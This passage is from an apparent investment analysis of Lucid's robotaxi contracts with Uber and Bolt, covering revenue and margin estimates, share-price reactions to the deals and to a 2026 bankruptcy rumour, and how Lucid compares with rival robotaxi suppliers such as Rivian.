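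The two models will arrive at different times, so robotaxi revenue would vary by year. If Lucid delivers the Gravity Plus evenly from 2027 to 2032 and the Midsize Plus evenly from 2029 to 2034, revenue would be about $136 million a year in 2027 and 2028, $345 million a year from 2029 to 2032, and $208 million a year in 2033 and 2034. Robotaxis would therefore bring in the least when Lucid is shortest of money, and the fleet would probably grow more slowly at first than this estimate assumes.

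Actual prices could be higher or lower. Fleet buyers usually negotiate a discount, and 20% off would reduce average revenue to $276 million a year. The self-driving equipment would raise the price. Charging an extra $30,000 per car for it would add $175 million to annual revenue, but Lucid's profit would hardly change if it paid suppliers almost as much for the parts.

### Why the margin matters more

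The next table shows what the cars would contribute each year at different gross margins, using the same stand-in prices throughout. The first is Lucid's third-quarter margin. The Bolt rows show what a future contract might be worth, and the lower of the two assumes that the EU's small-series limit still applies.

| Case | Revenue a year | Gross profit at −74% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
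| Uber, all 35,000 cars over six years | $345 million | −$254 million | $34 million | $69 million |
| Uber, half as many cars | $172 million | −$127 million | $17 million | $34 million |
| Bolt, 25,000 cars over six years | $208 million | −$154 million | $21 million | $42 million |
| Bolt, 1,500 cars a year | $75 million | −$55 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| Uber and Bolt in full | $553 million | −$408 million | $55 million | $111 million |

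Selling more robotaxis helps Lucid if its margin on them is positive, but adds to its losses if the margin is negative. Price has an even stronger effect than volume. Suppose Lucid would earn a 10% margin on Uber's cars at the stand-in prices, with the cars costing $310 million a year to build and yielding a profit of $34 million. A 20% discount would turn that profit into a loss of about the same size, while halving the number of cars would only halve the profit.

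The −74% margin is too low a figure to use in deciding whether to build one more car. It includes costs Lucid would bear anyway, such as depreciation on a mostly empty factory, and write-downs on cars it should not have built. The decision depends on the extra cost of parts, labour and delivery for each additional Gravity Plus. If that cost were $75,000, each sale at $81,750 would contribute $6,750 toward Lucid's fixed costs, even though the accounts might show a loss on the car. If it were $90,000, Lucid would lose $8,250 in cash on each sale. Lucid does not publish this cost for the Gravity, but it would be the most useful number for judging the Uber contract in its early years.

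The Midsize cars will be harder to sell at a profit because their revenue has to cover the cost of a new factory as well as their own parts. Lucid has reported low quotes from suppliers, which is encouraging, but at a price near $50,000, a cost overrun of $5,000 per car would wipe out a 10% margin.

Even the best case in the table is small beside Lucid's other expenses. Research, sales and administration cost $1.26 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.5 billion a year. The $111 million Lucid would earn from Uber and Bolt at a 20% margin would cover 16 days of that. After the planned $200 million in savings, Lucid would need about $11.6 billion of annual revenue at that margin to break even before interest. At $50,000 a car, it would have to sell 232,000 cars a year, almost everything its two finished plants could build. Sales of the more expensive Air and Gravity would somewhat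 reduce the number of cars needed.

### Income from technology and services

If Lucid licensed its platform or drive units for $20 million a year and spent little to support the customer, it would earn as much as from selling 4,000 Midsize cars at a 10% margin. That is nearly all of Uber's average yearly Midsize order. Lucid already has some experience with this kind of deal through its technology partnership with the British carmaker Aston Martin.

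The planned subscriptions for automated driving could work in a similar way. At an assumed price of $100 a month, 10,000 subscribers would bring in $12 million a year. But Lucid sells few cars, so subscription revenue will remain small until the Cosmos sells well. Lucid would also have to share that revenue with suppliers such as Nvidia if they charged for the software.

Lucid could also earn money after delivering a robotaxi by selling parts, repairs and data services to the fleet's owner. If 20,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover a billion miles, and each cent per mile that Lucid collected would add $10 million to its annual revenue. Neither Lucid nor Uber has announced that Lucid will receive a share of fares.

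Lucid Technologies, the unit meant to develop this business, is less than six months old, and Lucid does not appear to have published the unit's sales or profit. The medium-term plan due in early 2027 would be the obvious place to do so. Until then, technology income is a reasonable goal, but it cannot be counted toward the money Lucid needs for 2028.

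## How shareholders and analysts have reacted

Lucid's share price jumped 36% on the day of the first Uber deal and 7% on the day of the Bolt announcement. The first gain disappeared within ten weeks and the second within a month. The day before the first Uber deal, a Lucid share cost $22.90 in today's terms. On the afternoon of 4 November 2026 it traded at $3.46, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid (LCID) Surges 12.2% With No Confirmed Catalyst Yet* (2026). The shares lost about 85% of their value while Lucid's planned robotaxi sales grew from zero to 60,000 cars.

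### The share price on the main dates

Lucid proposed a 1-for-10 reverse split on the day of its first Uber deal in July 2025 and carried it out later that summer. The split merged every ten shares into one, which raised the share price tenfold but left the value of each investor's holding the same. The shares closed at $2.29 the day before the deal (Levine, 2025, *Why Shares of Lucid Are Accelerating Higher Today*) and at $3.12 on the day (*Stock Market Today*, 2025). Adjusted for the split, those prices are $22.90 and $31.20.

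| Date | News | Previous close | Close | Change at close | Largest reported move during the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | First Uber deal; reverse split proposed | $22.90 | $31.20 | +36.2% | +39% |
| 14 April 2026 | Larger Uber deal; share sale; weak preliminary results; new chief executive | $9.24 | $8.80 | −4.8% | not available |
| 14 July 2026 | Report of a possible bankruptcy; Lucid's denial | about $5.50 | $4.62 | −16% | −57% |
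| 17 September 2026 | Bolt plan | about $4.01 | $4.30 | +7.1% | not available |
| November 2026 | Third-quarter results | not available | not available | not available | not available |
| 24 November 2026 | First tests with no supervisor on board | not available | not available | not available | not available |

News reports gave figures from 30% to 39% for the July 2025 rise in Lucid's share price because they measured it at different times. Levine gave 30.1% at 10 a.m., Reuters' *Uber to Invest $300 Million in EV Maker Lucid* gave 32.6% for the morning, and Bloomberg's *Lucid Shares Soar With Robotaxi Plan, Stock Split* (2025) gave the peak of 39%. *Stock Market Today* credited both the Uber deal and the reverse split, but a reverse split adds no value, so the deal was probably the main cause.

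By 23 September 2025 the shares had fallen back below their pre-deal price. Asianet Newsable (2025) reported that a new analyst's target of $26 was about 17% above that day's close, implying a close of roughly $22.20.

The fall of 14 April 2026 is harder to interpret because Lucid released good and bad news together. Along with the larger Uber deal, it announced the share sale and preliminary revenue of $280–284 million, when analysts had expected $433.8 million. Kirby McInerney's *LCID INVESTOR REMINDER* (2026) attributes the fall to the share sale and the weak revenue. That explanation is plausible, though Kirby McInerney is a law firm seeking clients among Lucid's shareholders and has an interest in it. The larger Uber order was not enough to offset the other news. Nine days later the shares traded near $6.75, another 23% lower.

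The law firm's notice concerns a class action for investors who bought between 25 February and 13 April. They allege that Lucid hid the effect of the Gravity's seat problem and overstated improvements in its manufacturing and deliveries. The robotaxi plan depends on the same factory, although the lawsuit is not about that plan.

Lucid's shares rose 8.5% during the afternoon of 26 June 2026, which StockStory's *Why Lucid (LCID) Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed to enthusiasm about the Uber programme. Six days later they fell 8.2%, almost exactly offsetting that rise. StockStory's *Why Lucid (LCID) Shares Are Plunging Today* (2026) reported that the fall came after Lucid replaced several top managers and announced 3,953 deliveries for the second quarter, when analysts had expected 4,618.

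Even with closing prices, investors' reaction to the November events would be hard to judge because each event contained more than one piece of news. The quarterly results showed lower cash use but also a larger loan from PIF. The 24 November announcement covered the first tests without a supervisor and a 2027 launch date, as Kothari reported. The date may not have surprised investors, since StockStory had already reported in June that the launch would be in 2027.

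### The AlixPartners report

Lucid's sharpest share-price swings of 2026 followed a report unrelated to robotaxis. On 14 July the website electric-vehicles.com, citing anonymous sources, reported that Lucid had asked AlixPartners, a consultancy that specialises in troubled companies, to examine taking Lucid private or filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Going private would take its shares off the stock exchange, and Chapter 11 is an American court procedure that lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. The website said Lucid had made no decision, according to Reuters' Sriram. CBT News' *Lucid denies bankruptcy, take-private rumors after stock plunges 41%* reported that the website also claimed AlixPartners had urged Lucid to restructure further in the United States and Europe and to concentrate on the Gravity.

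The shares fell as low as $2.37, and volatility halted trading several times. Sriram put the largest fall at 57%, while CBT News and TNW's *Lucid shares plunged 40% on a bankruptcy rumour from an EV blog* put it at just over 40%. The higher figure matches a fall from the previous close of about $5.50 to $2.37. The lower one may come from a data service that left out some trades around the halts.

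Within hours, Lucid called the rumours "completely false" in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and denied that its board had formed a special committee to consider such options. It said it had enough liquidity to operate "well into next year". It also said that AlixPartners was helping to improve execution and strengthen operations so that Lucid could make full use of its technology and products. According to Lucid, the consultancy was doing "nothing else" and had not recommended bankruptcy.

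That wording did not rule out that the consultancy had studied bankruptcy without recommending it. Napoli went further the next day and wrote that the board had explored neither option (Alvarez, 2026, *Lucid CEO Silvio Napoli doubles down on Chapter 11 denial*). On 16 July, AlixPartners said that it had given no advice on bankruptcy or a take-private deal and that Lucid had not asked for any (Alvarez, 2026, *AlixPartners confirms it was never asked to advise Lucid on Chapter 11*). Lucid sent the website a letter demanding a correction, but the website stood by its story. In September, Napoli again said that Lucid had hired the consultancy to help with its turnaround plan, according to 财联社.

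The denials are more convincing than the original report. Napoli and AlixPartners put their names to specific statements that internal documents could disprove, while the website relied on anonymous sources. Lucid also continued to borrow from PIF, which enlarged its loan in November. But the report was more accurate about strategy. In August Lucid delayed the Cosmos, which leaves it relying on the Gravity for longer. Lucid's assurance about liquidity was accurate but depended on its owner, PIF. Lucid had drawn $800 million from PIF's loan only eight days before the rumour.

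The shares were trading at $5.95 before the market opened on 16 July, according to Benzinga's *Lucid Stock, Down About 44% This Year, Skyrockets Over 28%* (2026). That was 8% above their price before the rumour, so investors appear to have believed the denials. Their first reaction still shows how seriously they took the risk of bankruptcy, which could leave ordinary shareholders with nothing.

### Analysts' reasons for optimism

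Andres Sheppard of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald made the clearest favourable case. In September 2025 he raised his price target, the price he expected the shares to reach, from $20 to $26. GuruFocus reported that he cited the deliveries Lucid could now expect from Uber and a separate agreement with the Saudi government. Cantor also thought Lucid could win more robotaxi business for the Air, the Midsize platform and other versions of the Gravity.

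Sheppard was right about further deals. Uber enlarged its programme in April 2026, and Bolt announced its plan in September. But the deals did not raise Lucid's share price. Sheppard had already cut his target to $14 in February 2026, and his rating was neutral throughout.

His point about expected deliveries is stronger for Uber, which must buy vehicles if certain conditions are met, than for Bolt, which has placed no order. Neither programme added much to Lucid's sales in 2026.

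Supporters can also cite Uber's investment as outside approval of Lucid's cars. It is stronger evidence than praise in a press release because Uber has put its own money at risk. But Uber also wants a supply of robotaxis, so it could find the investment worthwhile even if other shareholders lost money. Uber invested $200 million in April at about $8.32 a share. At $3.46 a share, those shares were worth about $83 million.

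### Analysts' reasons for doubt

Wedbush, another investment firm, was sceptical on the day of the first Uber deal. Bloomberg quoted it as calling Lucid "somewhat of broken company in public markets" that would need more capital to build the cars Uber wanted. Lucid did need more money, and raised $1.05 billion the following April, but the Uber programme was not the main reason. Lucid's losses on its ordinary business were far larger than its likely spending on the Gravity robotaxis.

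Other firms became more cautious in 2026. MarketBeat collected the ratings up to March, and MarketBeat (2026) those up to June:

| Firm | Date | Rating | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stifel | November 2025 | Hold | $17, down from $21 |
| Baird | January 2026 | not given | $14 |
| Royal Bank of Canada | February 2026 | Sector perform | $10 |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | Underperform | $10 |
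| Cantor Fitzgerald | May 2026 | Neutral | $14 |
| Benchmark | May 2026 | Hold, down from buy | not given |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | not given | $5 |

By June, MarketBeat counted one buy rating and seven holds. The price targets were less useful than the ratings because analysts revised the targets more slowly than the shares fell. Lucid closed at $5.14 in mid-June, when Cantor's target was still nearly three times that price. Morgan Stanley's $5 target was the most accurate of these, but the shares had fallen below it by November.

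Doubts about Lucid's timing have proved justified. In April, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Tanks 10%* (2026) listed the Midsize production ramp and the San Francisco robotaxi launch as events that could lift the shares that year. Both have since slipped to 2027. The Bolt plan was also at risk of delay from the start because, as Lambert pointed out, it relies on the platform that Lucid had just delayed.

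Dilution explains only a small part of the fall in Lucid's share price in 2026. The new shares issued in the first half of the year would alone have lowered the price by 17%, but by 17 September it was down 61.5% for the year, according to StockStory's *Why Are Lucid (LCID) Shares Soaring Today* (2026). Investors had therefore cut their valuation of the whole company, probably in part because they expected it to need more money.

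### What a one-day move can show

A share price moves when investors change their estimate of a company's future, so a sharp move right after an announcement can show that the news surprised them. To measure the announcement's effect, an analyst has to separate it from market-wide moves, other company news and the share's normal swings.

Lucid's share price often moves sharply. StockStory counted 67 daily moves of more than 5% in the year before the Bolt announcement, or more than one trading day in four. If the moves followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 4.5%, and a move in either direction at least as large as the 7.1% rise on the Bolt news would occur about one day in nine. The size of that rise is therefore weak evidence that the announcement caused it, although the timing makes the announcement the most likely cause. The 36% rise on the first Uber deal was far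 outside the normal range.

StockStory wrote that investors considered the Bolt news meaningful but not enough to change their view of the business. It had used the same sentence when Lucid's shares rose on 26 June and fell on 2 July, so the sentence is boilerplate, not a judgement about Bolt. Explanations of daily share price moves can also rely on old news. Webull's *Why Is Lucid (LCID) Stock Rocketing Higher Today* attributed part of the July rebound to the partnership with Uber and Nuro, which was already a year old.

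Investors sometimes misunderstand the news. On 5 September 2025 the shares rose 13.8% after Sheppard appeared to raise his price target from $3 to $20, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Lucid Stock Soared Today* (2025). He had cut it by a third, because the old target was equivalent to $30 after the reverse split.

The size of the two share-price jumps after the robotaxi deals also suggests that investors were valuing more than the cars in the deals. Lucid had 327 million shares at the end of 2025. Even if it had only 300 million that July, adjusted for the reverse split, the first Uber deal added about $2.5 billion to its market value. At today's starting price, 20,000 Gravitys would bring in $1.6 billion of revenue, only a fraction of which could be profit. Investors must have expected more deals, thought Lucid was more likely to survive, or overreacted.

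The Bolt announcement added roughly $112 million. At $50,000 a car and a 10% gross margin, 25,000 cars would earn Lucid $125 million. That profit would arrive about five years later on average, if deliveries began in 2028 and took six years. Suppose investors gave Bolt a 50% chance of buying all the cars and wanted a return of 15% a year for waiting:

$125 million × 0.5 ÷ 1.15⁵ = $31 million

That is about 8 cents a share, while the price rose by 28 cents. A higher margin or better odds would narrow the gap, but investors may also have hoped that the deal would help Lucid raise money or attract other customers. The price does not show which of these reasons they had, or whether Lucid can build the cars on time, since nobody trading in September 2026 could know that.

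Later share price moves are also inconclusive. On 16 October the shares fell to about $3.17, well below their price before the Bolt news (24/7 Wall St., *Lucid (LCID) Drops 9.6% in a Single Session to $3.17*, 2026). On 22 October, the day after news of Bolt's software choice, they rose 10.5% during trading, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Surges 10.5% in a Single Session to $3.49* (2026) gave no cause. They rose even more on 4 November, again with no confirmed reason. Investors would learn much more about the plan from a signed Bolt order with a price and delivery dates than from any of these moves.

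## Whether any carmaker can become a robotaxi supplier

Lucid's robotaxi plans would be worth more if few other carmakers could supply robotaxis, but some people think all carmakers may become suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, came close to this view in October 2025. Gizmodo's *Nvidia and Uber Say They’re Building a 100,000-Vehicle Robotaxi Network* reported him saying that Nvidia had designed Hyperion so that "every car company in the world could create cars", including robotaxis. Khosrowshahi predicted in February 2026 that every new car sold in ten years would be capable of Level 4, according to TBPN Digest's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi* (2026). Both men have a business interest in these forecasts, because Nvidia sells the computers for such cars and Uber wants a wide choice of them.

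The reasoning behind the thesis is that a carmaker can buy a driving system from Nuro, Nvidia, Mobileye or Wayve instead of developing one, and that Uber and Bolt already have the riders. The carmaker only has to build cars, as it always has. *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's product as a complete system "that automakers can just use", and newer electric Mercedes models already use it for driver assistance. In Munich, Uber and the software developer Autobrains announced a robotaxi programme on Hyperion without naming the carmaker, as Nvidia reported. They may already have picked one, but the omission suggests that the car was not the main selling point.

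The best working example is in Dallas, where the driving-system developer Avride uses the Hyundai Ioniq 5, a family car that costs roughly half as much as a Gravity. *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026) reports more than 100,000 paid rides through Uber and over two million autonomous miles. Avride started the service with a specialist on board, so the total is stronger evidence that an ordinary car can do taxi work than that the driver can be removed.

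The thesis is weakest on the driving system. In late November 2026, Kothari counted only Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as offering driverless paid rides in the United States. All three developed their own driving systems, which a carmaker cannot simply order for its own robotaxi. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) put most of Uber's other technology partners a couple of years behind Waymo. According to *Nvidia's audacious bet to become the real winner in self-driving cars* (2026), Nvidia found in internal tests that Tesla's supervised system needed only one or two interventions on routes of 500–600 km, and that Nvidia's own system had a sizeable gap to close. Suppliers have made more progress abroad. WeRide has carried Uber's passengers without a driver in Abu Dhabi since November 2025.

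The technology writer and investor Om Malik doubted the partnership when Uber announced its first Lucid deal. Malik (2025) expected companies that control the whole system, such as Waymo, to keep an advantage in technology and data. He compared Uber, Nuro and Lucid to Google, T-Mobile and HTC, which launched the first Android phone against Apple's iPhone. Android went on to run most of the world's smartphones, so the comparison suggests better prospects for the alliance than Malik intended. It is less encouraging for Lucid, because HTC, which built that first phone, later lost its market to bigger manufacturers and sold much of its phone engineering team to Google.

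### How other robotaxi programmes work

The table compares the main alternatives to Lucid's programmes. The size of the Stellantis fleet comes from MarketBeat (2025).

| Programme | Vehicle | Driving system | Volume | Money | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian for Uber | R2 SUV | Rivian's own | 10,000, then at least 40,000 if the companies agree on a price | Up to $1.25 billion from Uber for Rivian shares | Signed March 2026; first cities in 2028 |
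| Volkswagen for Uber | ID. Buzz van | Mobileye's | Thousands over ten years | No investment announced | Announced April 2025, with Los Angeles first |
| Stellantis for Uber | Van and small-car platforms | Nvidia's | 5,000 at first | No investment announced | Announced October 2025; production planned from 2028 |
| Hyundai for Waymo | Ioniq 5 | Waymo's | No number in the announcement | Not disclosed | Announced October 2024 |
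| Geely for Waymo | Van from its Zeekr brand | Waymo's | No number in the announcement | Not disclosed | Announced December 2021 |
| BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan on Hyperion | Various | Nvidia's or another developer's | No number in the announcement | Not disclosed | Announced March 2026 |
| Tesla | Cybercab | Tesla's own | Almost all for its own fleet | Tesla pays | First customer deliveries hoped for in 2026 |
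| Zoox | Purpose-built, with no steering wheel | Zoox's own | For its own fleet | Amazon, its owner, pays | Joined Uber's app in November 2026 |

A carmaker can supply robotaxis without having its own driving software. Hyundai, for example, agreed to deliver Ioniq 5s to Waymo with backup hardware and powered doors, and Waymo adds the rest. But announced plans can far exceed the number of cars deployed. In 2018, Waymo announced plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Paces. Seven years later, it had about 2,000 robotaxis on the road, according to Gizmodo, or 2.4% of the combined maximum. Jaguar has since stopped making the I-Pace, which forced Waymo to find other cars. Lucid's Midsize robotaxi could also be discontinued if the ordinary Midsize models sold badly.

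Tesla and Zoox leave no room for an outside carmaker. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* that Elon Musk expects nearly all Cybercabs to stay in Tesla's fleet. Tesla is therefore not bidding against Lucid for Uber's orders. It could still hurt Lucid, because Uber would need fewer cars if passengers chose cheap Cybercab rides instead. Axios lists low manufacturing costs and a large charging network among Tesla's advantages.

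General Motors' experience suggests that a carmaker needs more than the ability to build a robotaxi. GM had the factories, the cars and its own driving-system company, Cruise, but in December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work after spending more than $10 billion. It now develops automated driving for private customers. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, says this work will eventually converge with robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). GM could then enter the robotaxi market with a car whose development private buyers had already paid for.

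### Rivian's contract with Uber

Rivian is the closest comparison to Lucid. Both are loss-making American makers of electric cars, and Rivian's R2, like Lucid's Cosmos, is a midsize SUV. The main difference is that Rivian is developing its own Level 4 system, so it plans to do two of the four jobs in a robotaxi service, while Lucid does one.

Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026) commits Uber to buying far fewer cars than the often-reported figure of up to 50,000. Uber must buy 10,000 robotaxis in a first phase, after Rivian has met conditions that are redacted in the public copy. It must buy the other 40,000 or more only if the companies agree on a price by a deadline. The agreement also lists seven exceptions to Uber's purchase obligation, all redacted. Separately, Uber is to buy some R2s that have the hardware for Level 4 and can become robotaxis later.

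In return for these commitments, Uber obtained a good deal of control:

- For a set number of cars, Rivian has to give Uber its best price.
- Rivian may not sell cars with its Level 4 system to Uber's direct competitors during an exclusivity period.
- Uber has the first right to launch the robotaxi in a new market before Rivian launches it there with a competitor.
- Uber alone decides what riders pay.

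Uber is still free to buy from other carmakers. Rivian has to obtain the permits for its driving system, while Nuro obtains the permits for the Lucid cars in California.

According to Rivian's *Form 8-K* (2026), Uber pays $300 million for Rivian shares at the start and up to $950 million more at four milestones, some of which require proof of how well the automated driving system performs. Uber will also pay licence fees for the software. In the same filing, Rivian said it no longer expected positive adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation) in 2027 because it would spend more on automated driving. A carmaker has to fund the software before it can earn income from it, and Lucid could hardly afford to do so.

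Lucid's terms are better than Rivian's in some ways. Uber's conditional guarantee to Lucid covers 35,000 cars, three and a half times as many as Rivian's first phase. CleanTechnica's *Look out Tesla, there's a new robotaxi in town* (2026) reported that those cars are exclusive to Uber's service. Lucid could still make a plan with Bolt, one of Uber's main European rivals. Rivian probably could not do that with its Level 4 cars during its exclusivity period.

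Uber's investments also give a rough idea of how it values each partner's contribution. Its investment of up to $1.25 billion in Rivian works out at up to $25,000 for each of 50,000 cars. Uber has put $500 million into Lucid, or about $14,300 for each of 35,000 cars. Adding the roughly $500 million that Uber has committed to Nuro, according to Carscoops, brings the total to about $28,600 a car. Uber is therefore investing a similar amount per car, including the driving system, in both programmes, but Lucid gets only half of the money in its programme because the rest goes to Nuro. These investments buy shares and are not part of the cars' price, and Rivian must reach milestones to receive most of its funding.

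### What the car needs

Like the Gravity, any robotaxi needs backup steering, braking and power. According to Gizmodo, Ali Kani, who ran Nvidia's automotive business when it presented Hyperion in 2025, said the design lets a car stop safely if any computer or sensor fails. But Hyperion does not include the brakes, steering or power supply, so each carmaker has to provide backups for those.

Lucid has presented this as its particular strength. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that when Uber first invested, Winterhoff said the money validated Lucid's "fully redundant zonal architecture". In a zonal design, a few computers each control everything in one part of the car, which shortens the wiring and makes backup connections easier to add. This is an advantage over older models with dozens of separate control units. But large parts makers such as Bosch and ZF sell backup braking and steering systems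 to the whole industry, and most new electric cars already take their main commands electronically. A rival doesn't have to invent these parts, though it needs time and money to fit and test them.

The car also has to last. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that robotaxis on its app often make from the mid-20s to the low 30s of trips a day. At 28 a day, one car makes about 10,000 trips a year and more than 60,000 in six years, and passengers open and close its doors on every trip. CleanTechnica quoted Lucid's argument that "the things that make a Lucid an exceptional vehicle" also make it a good robotaxi. That argument covers range, space and comfort, but not hinges, seat fabric or the price of a replacement bumper. Toyota and Hyundai have decades of experience with cars that taxi drivers wear out, while Lucid has little. The quality problems that delayed the Cosmos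 are not encouraging.

Lucid could stand out for its low cost per mile, and a rough calculation shows how much its efficiency is worth. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A car that travels 4 miles per kilowatt-hour uses 3.75 cents of electricity a mile, and one that reaches the 5.5 miles Lucid promises for Lunar uses 2.73 cents. Over 300,000 miles, the saving is about $3,100. At 4.5 miles per kilowatt-hour, a more likely figure for a crossover, it is only $1,250. Efficiency also allows a smaller battery, but the car's price should already reflect that saving. If a rival's car were otherwise equal and cost Uber $5,000 less than a Midsize Plus, the electricity saving would not make up the difference.

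At least ten carmakers, including Lucid, have built or announced Level 4 vehicles that use another company's driving system or serve another company's app. The others are Rivian, Volkswagen, Stellantis, Hyundai, Geely, BYD, Isuzu, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz. HotHardware's *NVIDIA & Uber Partner To Accelerate Roll Out Of 100K AI-Powered Robotaxis* lists Mercedes-Benz among the users of Nvidia's system. Ten is far from every carmaker, but three or four serious bidders are enough for a competitive tender.

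Some of the ten carmakers cannot bid in every market. A federal rule adopted in January 2025 largely bars Chinese carmakers from selling connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year. The rule protects Lucid from BYD and Geely there, but not in Europe, where both companies already sell cars and where Bolt wants its 25,000 robotaxis.

### Why buyers could press prices down

Factory capacity will not be scarce. S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026) forecasts that sales of Level 4 vehicles for mobility services will grow from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035, which would be less than 1% of all light-vehicle sales. Four factories the size of AMP-2 could build the 2035 total. If ten carmakers prepare for a market of that size, most will have unused capacity and a reason to cut prices. The small market may also deter some of them. Toyota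 sells around ten million vehicles a year and might reasonably leave the business to others for now, whereas even 10,000 cars a year would be a large order for Lucid.

Uber is already spreading its purchases among carmakers. Yildirim (2026), in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, reported that Khosrowshahi expects Uber to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) puts the planned fleet at 120,000. If that includes all the Lucids and Rivians, those two makers would supply 71% of it. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a broker's summary, describes the 120,000 as a take-or-pay commitment, under which a buyer pays even if it does not take the goods. That cannot yet be true of 40,000 Rivians that have no agreed price.

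Asked about Waymo in August, Khosrowshahi said that Uber did not want to be "dependent on one partner". The same policy applies to Lucid. He also praised the R2 for its "very affordable bill of materials" (the cost of its parts), which Lucid also promises for its Midsize platform. Uber will be able to compare the two cars in service and use the results when it next negotiates prices with either company.

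Uber's direct relationship with customers gives it a further advantage. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, counts more than 30 autonomous partners and says Khosrowshahi wants them to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, the booking and the payment. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, reports that Uber is also lobbying in Washington, D.C., and New Jersey for a "hybrid network" rule that would require driverless cars to share a platform with human drivers. Such a rule could bring Waymo's cars onto Uber's app in those places, which would reduce Uber's need to buy cars from Lucid.

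The driving-system developer also has a better kind of income than the carmaker. Uber buys Lucid's cars but pays Nuro a licence fee for every mile, according to Axios' *Cash cab* (2025). At a 10% gross margin, Lucid would earn $5,000 once on a $50,000 Midsize robotaxi. Nuro would collect about the same amount over 300,000 miles from a fee of 1.7 cents a mile. Nuro has to cover costs from that fee, including remote assistance and software updates, but unlike Lucid, it earns more the more the car is driven.

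### What would keep a buyer with Lucid

Uber cannot use most of its alternatives yet. Its executives have said that most of its autonomous-vehicle agreements will take years to produce results, TTNews reported. Its exclusive arrangement with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta ends in 2028, when Waymo plans to move to its own app there, according to Kothari. Uber will want other driverless cars in both cities by then, so a carmaker that can deliver on time has some bargaining power, even if its car isn't unique.

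Changing cars is also slow. Nuro's year and a half of work on the Gravity included adapting its software to the car's sensor positions, braking and steering. A second model should take less time, because Nuro can reuse much of the software and its safety evidence. But Uber would still have to start well before it wanted to switch, and in Europe the new car would need its own type approval. These delays protect Lucid during the life of a model, but much less when a fleet wears out after about six years and the buyer has to choose a replacement anyway.

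Uber is reducing some of these costs for its software partners. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a new division, Uber AV Labs, is equipping hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record ride-hailing situations. It also reported that the division will share what it develops with Uber's partners. More developers could then offer Uber a good driving system, perhaps in a car from a maker other than Lucid.

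Uber's $500 million investment ties it to Lucid less than the size of the sum suggests. Uber generated more than $10 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026, so the investment equals about 18 days of free cash flow. The fall in Lucid's share price has already wiped out much of its value. Uber would rather not lose the rest, but it would not overpay by several thousand dollars on each of 25,000 cars to protect it. An extra $5,000 per car would cost Uber $125 million.

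Contracts tie customers to Lucid more strongly. Uber can buy fewer cars than it has guaranteed only if it renegotiates or a condition of the deal is not met. Bolt has not guaranteed any purchases, so competitors are a greater threat to Lucid in Europe than in America.

### Lucid's two driving systems

Lambert reported that Lucid's robotaxis will use the Nuro Driver for Uber and Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack for Bolt. Lucid does not write its own driving software, so it benefits from using two developers. If Nuro ran out of money or lost its permits, Lucid would still have Bolt as a customer. By working with both developers, Lucid should also learn to build a car that accepts different systems, which would help it sell to a third customer.

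It also means more work, because Nuro and Nvidia may want different sensors in different places, and Lucid would have to test each combination for cooling, crash safety and electrical failure. Each system also needs its own safety evidence. Nuro uses an Nvidia computer, so Lucid's engineers can reuse some of the wiring and cooling. But Lucid has just cut jobs, and larger carmakers can spread the same engineering work over far more vehicles.

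The second system adds little to Lucid's bargaining power because the customers choose the software. If Uber demands lower prices, Lucid cannot threaten to install Alpamayo instead, and Bolt could put Alpamayo in a Volvo. By contrast, if Rivian's system works, a customer that wants it has to buy a Rivian.

### San Francisco in 2027 and 2028

Uber's plans for San Francisco show how quickly Lucid could lose its head start. Uber expects to launch cars with Nvidia's driving software there in the same year as the Gravity, and Khosrowshahi said in August that Rivian's R2 would perhaps follow in 2028. Waymo already carries passengers there through its own app.

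For much of 2027, Lucid may therefore be one of the few carmakers with a finished robotaxi that Uber can buy in quantity, but that robotaxi is the expensive Gravity. By the time the Midsize Plus enters production in late 2028, Uber could already have months of data on what an R2 costs to run.
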